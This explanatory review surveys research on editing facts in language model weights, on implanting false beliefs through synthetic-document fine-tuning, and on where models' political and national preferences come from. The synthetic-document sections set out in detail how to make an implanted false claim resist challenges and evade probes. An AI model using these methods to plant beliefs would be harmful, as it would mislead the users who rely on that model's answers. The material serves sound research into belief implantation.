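To test single edits, Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements paired with rewordings and questions about neighbouring subjects. For example, if an edit moves a landmark to another city, the neighbours are other landmarks whose locations should not change. The table gives their results for GPT-J on 2,000 edits, each made separately.

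| Method | New answer preferred | Also in rewordings | Neighbours keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning either changed neighbouring facts too or failed on half the rewordings, while ROME did well on both tests. But the scoring is lenient because it only compares the probabilities of the old and new answers, so an edit can pass even if the model would say something else.

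Researchers edited GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in the physical sciences. The edit also changed related text about Curie, and the model made up details to fit it. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and text from models edited with limited fine-tuning. They were more likely to find the ROME text consistent with the new fact, but less likely to find it more fluent.

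An edit is less likely to change answers that follow from the edited fact but start from a different subject. ROME derives its key from the subject's name, so an edit to Tarnwick changes what the model retrieves when the prompt contains "Tarnwick". A question about what office Peter Voss holds produces a different key, and the edit may barely change what the model retrieves for it. Meng, Bau and colleagues note that ROME needs a separate edit for each direction of a fact.

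Singh measured the precision of edits using RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the consequences of an edit and other facts that should stay the same. He made 100 edits, each on a fresh copy of the model. For comparison, he left the weights unchanged and had a program retrieve the new fact and put it in the prompt.

| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| ROME | 13.1% | 14.5% |
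| AlphaEdit | 14.1% | 16.8% |
| New fact in the prompt | 39.6% | 43.8% |

On Qwen, a newer model, neither edit made a clear difference, since a gap of one or two points means little with 100 edits. Both models could work out many more of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt. The weakness therefore seems to lie more in how the edit stores the fact than in the models' ability to reason from it. Slocum and colleagues later compared AlphaEdit with training on synthetic documents, which present a fact in many more contexts.

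### What happens after many edits

Small side effects from individual edits can add up. In the two-dimensional example, a second ROME edit with the key (0.6, 0.8) would shift the output of the first edit by 0.6 times the second correction. The ROME formula does not protect the first edit, because C describes only the original text.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues tested two methods of storing 10,000 real facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, in GPT-J. With MEMIT, which computes all the edits together, the model correctly answered 96.7% of the questions and 89.7% of their rewordings, and its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it correctly answered 21.0% of the questions, down from 26.4% before editing, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

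ROME can fail much earlier than that. Singh found that 25 sequential edits reduced both locality and retention of earlier edits to zero in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. MEMIT kept both at 100% throughout the same test on GPT-J. Singh had earlier claimed that weight editing in general is unstable under repeated edits, but these results led him to limit the claim to ROME.

But retention and locality can both look good in a model that no longer works. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits from CounterFact in two models with about seven billion weights, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. He used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to about chance on MMLU:

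- AlphaEdit on Qwen scored 27.5%.
- MEMIT on Mistral scored 24.3%.
- LoRA with aggressive settings on Mistral scored 21.3%.

Edit success stayed at 100% throughout and locality looked normal, but a model can prefer the new answer to the old one and still be useless for anything else. MEMIT lowered Qwen's MMLU score only from 62.8% to 60.5%, so a developer can't infer from one model that a method is safe on another. Anand used the published settings, except for estimating the statistics of ordinary keys from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which may have made MEMIT and AlphaEdit less stable.

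### Judging evidence after an edit

Anand also looked for damage that MMLU might miss. Many assistants answer from both their weights and retrieved documents, and have to choose when the two disagree. He took facts that none of the edits concerned and gave each model a passage that supported or contradicted its original answer. He then measured

M = log p(alternative answer) − log p(remembered answer)

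A model that can tell good evidence from bad should have a large positive or negative M when the case is clear. It should therefore make fewer mistakes if the developer lets it answer only when M is far from zero. Anand tested this by ranking questions from most to least confident and averaging the error rate as the model answered more of them. This average rose by 0.102 after 1,000 MEMIT edits on Qwen, compared with 0.005 after random changes of similar size to a model's weights.

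The same thing happened with a gentler LoRA setting that left the MMLU score unchanged. The average error rose by 0.107, more than it did after random damage that cut MMLU to 37.3%. Loss of general ability is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the LoRA model became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

In a more realistic test, a search program gave the models a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for every question. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% after MEMIT and 47.1% after gentle LoRA. Few real searches would return such a misleading mixture, and most of the Qwen results come from 174 facts. On Mistral, the size of the effect varied threefold depending on the order in which the same 1,000 edits were made. The study is good evidence that edits can damage this skill, but it doesn't establish how much damage to expect in another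 model.

### Editors built for long sequences

MEMIT stored 10,000 facts without harm when it computed the edits together, but a developer keeping a model up to date receives facts one at a time. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared the two situations on Llama 3 8B. Applied one edit at a time, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits, while editing all the facts together still worked at 10,000.

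They traced the difference to the growth of the weights. With methods that ignore earlier edits, the upper limit on the size of the edited matrix grows in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit takes the keys of earlier edits into account, which slows this growth to logarithmic. Their method keeps a running total of the products kkᵀ and measures each gap against the original weights. After every edit, the result equals the solution for all edits so far, and the upper limit stops growing. The proof assumes that keys and corrections stay below a fixed size, which may not hold once a model begins to collapse. The result also equals the full solution only if the edits in one layer don't change the targets in the next.

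The table shows how a MEMIT version of this method performed on Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | zsRE, 1,000 edits | zsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 98.8% | 91.3% | 94.8% | 90.9% |
| Rewordings | 54.4% | 49.0% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| Locality | 11.3% | 8.8% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

The model did not collapse, since its MMLU score fell by only two or three points. But locality on CounterFact was already very low after 1,000 edits, and only about half of the edits carried over to rewordings. The model was stable in that later edits did little further harm, but these results don't show that each edit changes one fact without affecting related ones.

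Other recent editors normalise each update, rescaling it using a running average and spread of the inputs and gradients from all earlier edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two such editors over 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in 200 batches. Both performed well with normalisation and collapsed without it. Early edits helped later ones by making the running statistics more accurate. The paper's proof of long-term stability assumes that the drift in these statistics shrinks over time. The researchers measured this drift indirectly and found that it shrank, but a sudden change in the kind of facts a developer edits could break the assumption.

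*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) reports a method that remains stable over 50,000 edits. The method freezes the model's weights and stores each edit as a key and a value in a separate table attached to one layer. When a prompt produces activations close enough to a stored key, the method adds the matching value to the layer's output. On Llama 3.1 8B, the combined score for edit success, rewordings and locality stayed above 0.93 for all 50,000 zsRE edits. AlphaEdit's score fell from 0.82 after 2,000 edits to 0.08 after 10,000.

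Because the original weights never change, a prompt that matches no stored key gets exactly the original output. The hard part is deciding which prompts match. The zsRE questions about unrelated facts test this only mildly, because they are easy to tell apart from the edits. Singh points out that the usual tests of editors that rely on such matching have another gap. Each of the 1,689 questions he examined from three benchmarks had an edit that applied to it, so those questions could not test whether a program recognises when no edit applies.

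### How edits fare under later fine-tuning

Wen and Zhang's small experiment, described earlier, suggested that fine-tuning damages edits more easily than facts learned in pretraining. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* across 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows edit success on zsRE with 1,000 edits, before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions unrelated to the edits.

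| Model and editor | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

How well edits survive fine-tuning depends heavily on the model. Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but erased most of them in Llama 2. AlphaEdit usually lost more than MEMIT, though on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 it also started with a higher success rate. MEND, which trains a separate network to produce the weight changes, lost about 18 points in each of four models after fine-tuning with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. The paper gives the same MEMIT results for Llama 2 on both zsRE and CounterFact, which suggests a copying error, so some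 figures need caution.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is fragile because it stores edits in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, where fine-tuning can overwrite them without affecting the loss. But the gradient for W is built from the keys that the training text produces, so text that doesn't use those directions should leave W largely unchanged along them. The edits may instead fail because fine-tuning changes earlier layers, so that the subject's name no longer produces the key the edit was built for.

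Experiments with frozen layers fit this second explanation, though none of them tested it directly. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers that AlphaEdit had not edited in Llama 2, edit success still fell from 100% to 60.3%. Fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered it to 57.8%. Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and later fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40, which left the key and the edited matrix unchanged. The model then kept the edited facts as well as those from pretraining.

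How well an edit survives fine-tuning also depends on the editing method. In Wen and Zhang's tests, facts edited with MALMEN, which also uses a separate network to compute weight changes, survived best overall. ROME and MEMIT did worst on three of the four fine-tuning tasks. On the fourth, which used short factual statements in the same format as the edits, ROME did best. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to the format of the editing prompt, so fine-tuning in another format disturbs it more.

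Cheng and colleagues found that edits tended to survive fine-tuning when the new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano", and tended to disappear when it was rarer. Erasing an edit doesn't necessarily bring back the original answer. In one case, an edit had changed the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

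## Do documents implant a belief more deeply than an edit?

Editing one fact in a model's weights often doesn't change what the model says about other facts that follow from it. In pretraining, by contrast, a model is trained on many texts that state a well-known fact, use it or take it for granted. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this. A developer generates thousands of documents in which a chosen claim is true, then trains a finished model on them.

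Slocum and colleagues compared this method with AlphaEdit and with putting the claim in the prompt. They measured "belief depth", which is how closely an implanted claim behaves like a fact the model learned in pretraining. A deep belief should affect the model's work on related tasks, survive challenges, and produce activations similar to those for true statements. "Belief" here refers only to what the researchers can measure.

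### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The study used 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Recent event within the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some reports that contradict it |
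| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

Another claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. For each claim, the team wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. The description settles questions that the bare claim leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be as long if gravity followed an inverse-cube law.

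A language model then listed types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It proposed ideas for each type, wrote the documents, and criticised and revised them. For each claim, this produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, and cost roughly $80. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B on the documents with LoRA.

Training on these documents alone taught the model the claim, but with poor locality, meaning that the model also brought up the claim where it didn't belong. One false claim was that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had won unanimous approval after a strong trial. When asked in general terms how American regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model offered this drug as an example.

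Slocum and colleagues reduced the model's unwanted mentions of the subject in two ways. They mixed 40,000 ordinary web documents into the training data, so that the model also practised writing about other things. They also began each synthetic document with a fixed tag and left the tag out of the loss, so that the model could learn to raise the subject when it saw the tag without learning to produce the tag. Together these steps removed most of the unwanted mentions, though the model still brought up the subject somewhat more often than the original did.

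For the first rival method, prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim, and the team kept the most effective one. The second, AlphaEdit, calculates a weight change that links a subject to a new answer. It can't process a whole description, so the team split each description into single sentences and turned each one into an edit, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

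This conversion puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. Its edits work best when the subject and the answer are short and close together, but a sentence that short can lose its meaning. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and adding the details makes the edit less precise. Writing many different edits for each sentence did not consistently help. The comparison therefore shows that AlphaEdit implants a detailed story poorly, which is a harder task than changing one answer.

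### Using the claim without being asked about it

To test generality, the team gave the models tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the cake claim, they asked for code to run a smart oven and safety advice for commercial bakeries. They also asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens might wear out sooner. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth better, and the team left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

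Beliefs instilled by prompting or synthetic documents carried over well to these tasks, though the egregious claims had less effect on practical work such as coding. AlphaEdit did poorly. These results agree with Singh's comparison of edits with facts in the prompt.

One claim was that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a master's course in finance should require psychology, the model trained on documents recommended it and cited the invented research. The prompted model gave much the same answer. The edited model weighed the two options without using the claim.

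Training on English documents also changed the model's answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean about as much as in English, so the model had learned more than a set of English phrases.

The scores are less informative for events after the training data ends. The real events were often surprising, so the original model already found many of the false versions more likely than the true ones. It also declined to answer about half of the open questions on these events, and the scores leave out those refusals.

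### Challenging the model

The researchers challenged the claims by telling each model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. After this, the prompted models kept to the claim much less often, while the models trained on documents were barely affected.

For example, one set of documents described Kansas voting 52% to 48% in 2022 for a constitutional amendment that removed protections for abortion. In reality, 59% voted against it. After the warning, the model trained on the documents still answered that the amendment had passed and repeated the invented margin. The prompted and edited models both answered correctly that it had failed.

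The team also had Claude argue against each claim over four turns. The models trained on documents usually defended the claim, often citing supporting details from the documents, while the prompted models often conceded.

Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When asked about cakes, it mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still gave 450°F as the best temperature. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current reasoning training doesn't reward models for questioning what they have learned, so a model trained differently might do better.

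One possible explanation for this persistence is that the model is only pretending to believe what it was trained on. To test this, the team told an unmodified model to pretend that each false claim was true. It did so convincingly on ordinary questions. But when a wrong answer could have caused real harm, it stuck to the subtle claims and the false recent events much less often than the model trained on documents did. Pretence therefore doesn't explain the results well, at least for those two grades of claim.

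Evidence in the prompt was a more serious challenge. The trained models gave up the claim much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search that returned the false account swayed the original model about as much for most kinds of claim. The result therefore reflects a general tendency to trust retrieved documents and doesn't show that the implanted claims were especially weak. In practice, though, an assistant that can search the web may still find the truth about a claim its developer implanted.

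All these challenges take place in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, so they don't test durability.

### Why the inverse-cube law failed

Under the real law of gravity, doubling the distance between two objects reduces the force between them to a quarter. Under the inverse-cube law, it would fall to an eighth:

real law: F = Gm₁m₂/r²

implanted law: F = Gm₁m₂/r³

The model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a passage stating the false law and asked what was wrong with the passage, the model could identify the error. It still had access to the correct law, and which law it used depended on how the question was asked.

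For egregious claims in general, neither documents nor prompting reliably made the model choose the false description when it read the true and false ones side by side. A model that has learned basic physics from a very large corpus has learned many facts that conflict with the inverse-cube law, and 40,000 documents don't replace them all.

A developer can partly predict such failures before training a model on documents. The team first gave the untrained model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. That probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of the later tests. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility worked less well. The relationship is only a rough guide because the team tested just 24 claims.

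### Looking for the claim in the activations

A model could learn to state a claim while still representing it internally as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones about ordinary facts, such as whether a named organisation was an airline. They then applied the probes to the implanted claims and to the facts those claims contradicted.

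After training on documents, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the correct fact as false, except when the claims were the most blatantly false ones. But prompting produced much the same result, even though prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of a deep belief.

In a stricter test, the team searched for any direction in the activations that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about 20 false and 20 true claims, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each. The implanted true claims were a control, because without them a probe could separate the groups by detecting traces of synthetic text.

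The linear probes could identify most of the implanted falsehoods. The exceptions were all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five claims about earlier recent events, which the probes could not tell from facts the model had learned normally.

The claims that the probes did detect may still have changed the model's behaviour. The team found that one probe relied on features linked to conspiracy theories and hypothetical scenarios, but also to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. A probe may therefore have detected the documents' style rather than whether the model treated the claim as false.

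### Variety and repetition

Variety in the documents seems to make a claim carry over to related tasks. Slocum and colleagues always used 40,000 documents but varied the number of different prompts that generated them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Variety barely affected how well the model answered direct questions about the claim, but the model applied the claim to indirect questions far more often when the documents were more varied.

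This extends Chang and colleagues' finding that rewording a passage in pretraining helps a model with paraphrases. Paraphrases show the model different ways to state a fact. A recipe, a repair manual and a news story about a bakery would also connect the fact to different subjects, giving the model more occasions to use it.

Repetition can replace some of the documents. In another experiment, the team trained the model for the same number of steps on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000, so it saw each one 20 times. This didn't weaken its belief in the more plausible claims, but the share of answers that agreed with one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%. A smaller collection can therefore be enough if it is varied and the claim is believable.

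The total amount of text also mattered. Training usually began to implant a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. Making the documents more realistic helped much less, and attributing the claim to famous institutions instead of invented ones made no difference.

The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and intended to make a language model believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but hardly affected its belief in the others, although the model could recognise the documents as false when asked. Labelling text as false may therefore not stop a model from learning it.

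Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend a false claim was true. Once they removed those instructions, the model answered truthfully. They suggest that the training had changed how the model played a role without changing its ordinary answers.

### When false documents failed to suppress biology

O'Brien and colleagues tried using false documents against a whole subject rather than a single fact, targeting the biology they had filtered out of their training data. As described earlier, adding false biology late in training gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on it often raised test scores.

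They produced the false text by having Claude rewrite 24,453 biology papers in two ways. The milder version kept elementary biology but replaced advanced terms, names and numbers with wrong ones that would look plausible to a non-expert. The stronger version replaced the specialised content with vocabulary from high-school lessons about cells, which left the text partly nonsense.

The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly when the researchers later trained the model on real papers and tested it with multiple-choice questions. In the other tests, the documents either made no difference or made the model easier to attack.

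O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the rewritten papers made the model more familiar with general biology, and so better at picking the right option from superficial clues. This explanation is speculative but plausible, because answers on the original WMDP-Bio test are easy to guess. The milder rewrite also kept true elementary biology, which might help a model rule out some wrong answers.

Their other explanation is that the documents didn't describe a consistent alternative. Claude rewrote each paper separately, so two papers about the same organism could receive different false details. Later experiments by Slocum and colleagues support this explanation, since consistency between documents helped strengthen a claim. Those experiments also used thousands of documents for each claim, while most details in the biology papers probably appeared in only a few.

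Correcting this would take a lot of text. At 20 million tokens per claim, replacing 1,000 facts would require 20 billion tokens, two-fifths of the 50 billion that O'Brien and colleagues used in the late phase. Documents that covered several claims at once could reduce the amount, but neither study tested this on a whole subject.

The test may also have missed some of the false knowledge. Suppose a model learns an invented name for a protein from a rewritten paper. If that name isn't among the four options, the model must choose something else, and familiarity with the subject could help it choose correctly. Slocum and colleagues instead included the implanted falsehood among the options. The two results are compatible, because replacing a particular fact with a consistent alternative is a different task from leaving a model ignorant of a field.

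### Accepting the old answer and the new one

Replacing a fact should also make the model stop accepting the old version. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested this separately from whether a model can produce the new answer. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each. They then fine-tuned eight open models, each with 3 to 14 billion weights, on these sentences.

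To measure whether a model could produce a fact, they asked, for example, what cures the disease. To measure whether it could recognise the fact, they proposed a cure and asked whether it was correct, using both right and wrong proposals:

recognition score = ½ (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected)

A model that accepts everything therefore scores 50%.

All the models learned to recognise facts before they could produce them. With too little training, a model could often confirm the right cure but almost never name it. This gap couldn't be detected from the training loss, which could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed. A developer who tests only with yes-or-no questions may conclude too early that a model has learned a fact.

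The researchers then replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence and continued training. When asked an open question, the models now gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But they still answered yes when asked whether the old answer was correct, and they also accepted the new one.

If the mayor of Tarnwick changed from Maren to Voss, such a model would name Voss but still agree that Maren is mayor. It would score 50% for recognition when Maren is the wrong name proposed, no better than a model that agrees with everything. The usual measure of edit success would not detect this because it only tests whether the model answers "Voss".

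Davidson and colleagues attribute the problem to the training text, which supported the new answer but never stated that the old one was wrong. Real updates often omit this too. A news story about Voss's work as mayor may not mention that Maren has left office. Adding sentences that reject the old answer might help, but that remains to be shown.

The results of Slocum and colleagues seem different because their probes usually classified the old fact as false and the new claim as true. Their documents may have displaced the old fact more fully because they explained in detail why the new claim was true. But in most of their questions, they checked which of two versions an answer fitted better or made the model choose between them, so a model that would accept either version separately could still pass. The inverse-cube model used the false law but could also identify it as an error, so documents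 don't always remove the old knowledge.

### What further training does to a new fact

Davidson and colleagues also continued training their models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score. Recognition declined less in larger models and in those that had trained for longer on the invented facts.

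This suggests that a fact can seem to disappear after further training even though the model can still recognise it. It is also a reason to doubt that ordinary fine-tuning makes new facts durable. But ten sentences is far less text than the 40,000 documents used for one false claim. To compare the methods directly, researchers could implant the same facts with AlphaEdit and with varied documents, train both models on the same unrelated text, and then ask them about the old and new answers separately.

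## What decides the political views a model states?

Researchers measure a model's political views by asking it many opinion questions, such as whether Tarnwick should raise its taxes, and counting how many answers lean each way. A "view" here means only the model's tendency to answer one way, which can change with the wording or language of the question.

Researchers disagree about whether the political views a model states come from its pretraining corpus or from post-training. If they come from the corpus, a developer who wants to change them may have to rebalance trillions of tokens and train the model again, whereas a few thousand examples could be enough if they come from post-training.

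### Political text in the corpus

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured how much political text models train on. They chose three open models whose training collections don't overlap: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B. They drew between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six training sets, leaving out code and mathematics, and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

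| Training set | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Olmo, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Olmo, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

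Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set. The imbalance may be larger than the table shows, because the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones in a test on news articles. The post-training sets contain less political text than the pretraining sets, but that text is more one-sided.

The team then compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For the documents, they calculated

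stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

so 300 documents in favour of a policy and 100 against it would give a stance of 0.5. For the models, they used 239 statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings with 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement.

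The models' stances closely tracked those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with a training set. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.92 between base Olmo and its pretraining data, and 0.96 between the version later trained on example answers and those examples. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already established most of the match.

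But each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue. For base Olmo, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.99. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and could have been zero.

A model's stances can also correlate highly with a corpus's when the model's views are weak. Suppose a corpus has a stance of 0.6 on four issues and −0.6 on the other four, and a model has stances of 0.03 and −0.03 on the same issues. The correlation is 1, although the model is close to neutral on every issue. The base models did give weak signals. Pythia had no statistically clear stance on four of the eight issues, and Falcon and base Olmo each had none on two.

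The pretraining sets are also too similar for us to tell which text is responsible for a model's views. Their stances have an average correlation of 0.96, so a model trained on one set would probably match the others nearly as well. Olmo's post-training data leans the same way on all eight issues, so it could also explain the finished model's views.

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations and don't show that changing the data would change the model. To test that, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in the political balance of their training data, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology.

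### Training further on partisan text

An earlier experiment did change the text, but only after the models' initial pretraining. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size. They used one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from news outlets, and one of each from the discussion site Reddit. The team had removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful.

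Researchers placed each model on the political compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that gives an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text generally moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64.

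Feng and colleagues tried both more partisan text and longer training with RoBERTa, because they suspected that either would produce an extreme model. Its scores stayed well away from both ends of the scale, and its economic scores remained near the centre.

The shifts also affected how the models performed practical tasks. When trained to detect hate speech, models with left-leaning text in their training were better at recognising hatred of groups such as black and LGBTQ people, and those with right-leaning text were better at recognising hatred of men and white people. When trained to detect misinformation, each kind of model was less likely to flag it in outlets that shared its political leaning.

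This is evidence that political text can cause a political shift, which a correlation can't establish. However, the experiment started from trained models and added comparatively little text, so it's closer to fine-tuning than to choosing a corpus. The models are also far smaller and older than those Ceron and colleagues studied, and critics have objected to the political compass's vague statements and unclear scoring.

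### The same model before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the source of a different kind of view, namely which country a model sides with in a dispute. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, each from a different company and with 7 to 9 billion weights. The chat version has also had post-training, so if it favours a country and the base version doesn't, post-training is the likely cause.

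The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios with blanks for two countries. In one, a country shoots down another country's military aircraft for entering its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was an accident. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably, A or B. The researchers also asked which acted less justifiably, swapped the order of the countries, and repeated the scenarios with 28 pairs of countries. If a preference is real, the answer should reverse when the question is reversed. The main results use only the 31 scenarios where this usually happened.

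They report the preference for China in log-odds:

log-odds = log [p(answer favouring China) / p(answer favouring the other country)]

Raising e to the power of this number gives the odds. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from −0.15 in its base version to +2.91 in its chat version:

base: e^−0.15 = 0.86, or 0.86 to 1

chat: e^2.91 = 18.4, or 18.4 to 1

On a single question, those odds would mean the model chose China's side 46% of the time before post-training and 95% afterwards. The odds rose from 0.86 to 18, which is about a 21-fold increase, not the 18-fold shift reported in the paper's summary.

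The table shows the odds in China's favour for all four models from Chinese companies when prompted in English. Qwen is by far the strongest case.

| Model | Base, log-odds | Chat, log-odds | Base, odds | Chat, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | 0.86 | 18.4 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | 0.78 | 1.19 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

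Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. GLM and Baichuan moved in China's favour but finished near neutral, and Yi moved against China. The three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, all moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models moved in the direction Bladon and Bent expected based on where the company is located.

Six of seven models moving in the predicted direction is weak evidence of a general pattern. If each model were equally likely to move either way, the probability of at least six moving in that direction would be 8/128, or 0.0625. Including equally lopsided results in the opposite direction doubles this to 0.125. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a p-value of 0.032, with Qwen contributing the largest shift.

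The results for two of the six are also doubtful. GLM's base version behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some instruction training. Mistral's base version almost never answered with A or B, giving the two letters a combined probability of 0.0004, and its chat version gave them only 0.09 in English. Without these two, four of the five remaining models moved in the expected direction, and the same two-sided calculation gives a probability of 0.375.

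The scoring method also affects the results. Yi's chat version puts 40% of its first-token probability on an opening bracket instead of a letter, and Yi seemed to move in China's favour until the researchers corrected for this.

Mistral's results don't fully fit the idea that post-training makes a model favour its maker's country. Its chat version sided against France at odds of about 4 to 1 when prompted in English, but with France at about 1.6 to 1 when prompted in French. The size of this change is uncertain because few of the English answers were valid, but a score from one language isn't enough to describe the model's preference.

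### How firm is Qwen's preference?

The evidence for Qwen is much better. Both versions gave nearly all their probability to the two letters, so the difference doesn't come from failing to answer. Only the chat prompts began with a sentence acknowledging that both sides had valid perspectives, but the gap barely changed when both versions or neither received it. The pattern was similar for invented countries. Qwen favoured one with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, and disfavoured one with an English-sounding name, Bretherland.

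On questions about which country was more justified, a system prompt with an instruction to be neutral weakened the chat version's preference but did not remove it. The preference fell from +3.09 to +1.37, which lowered the odds from 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

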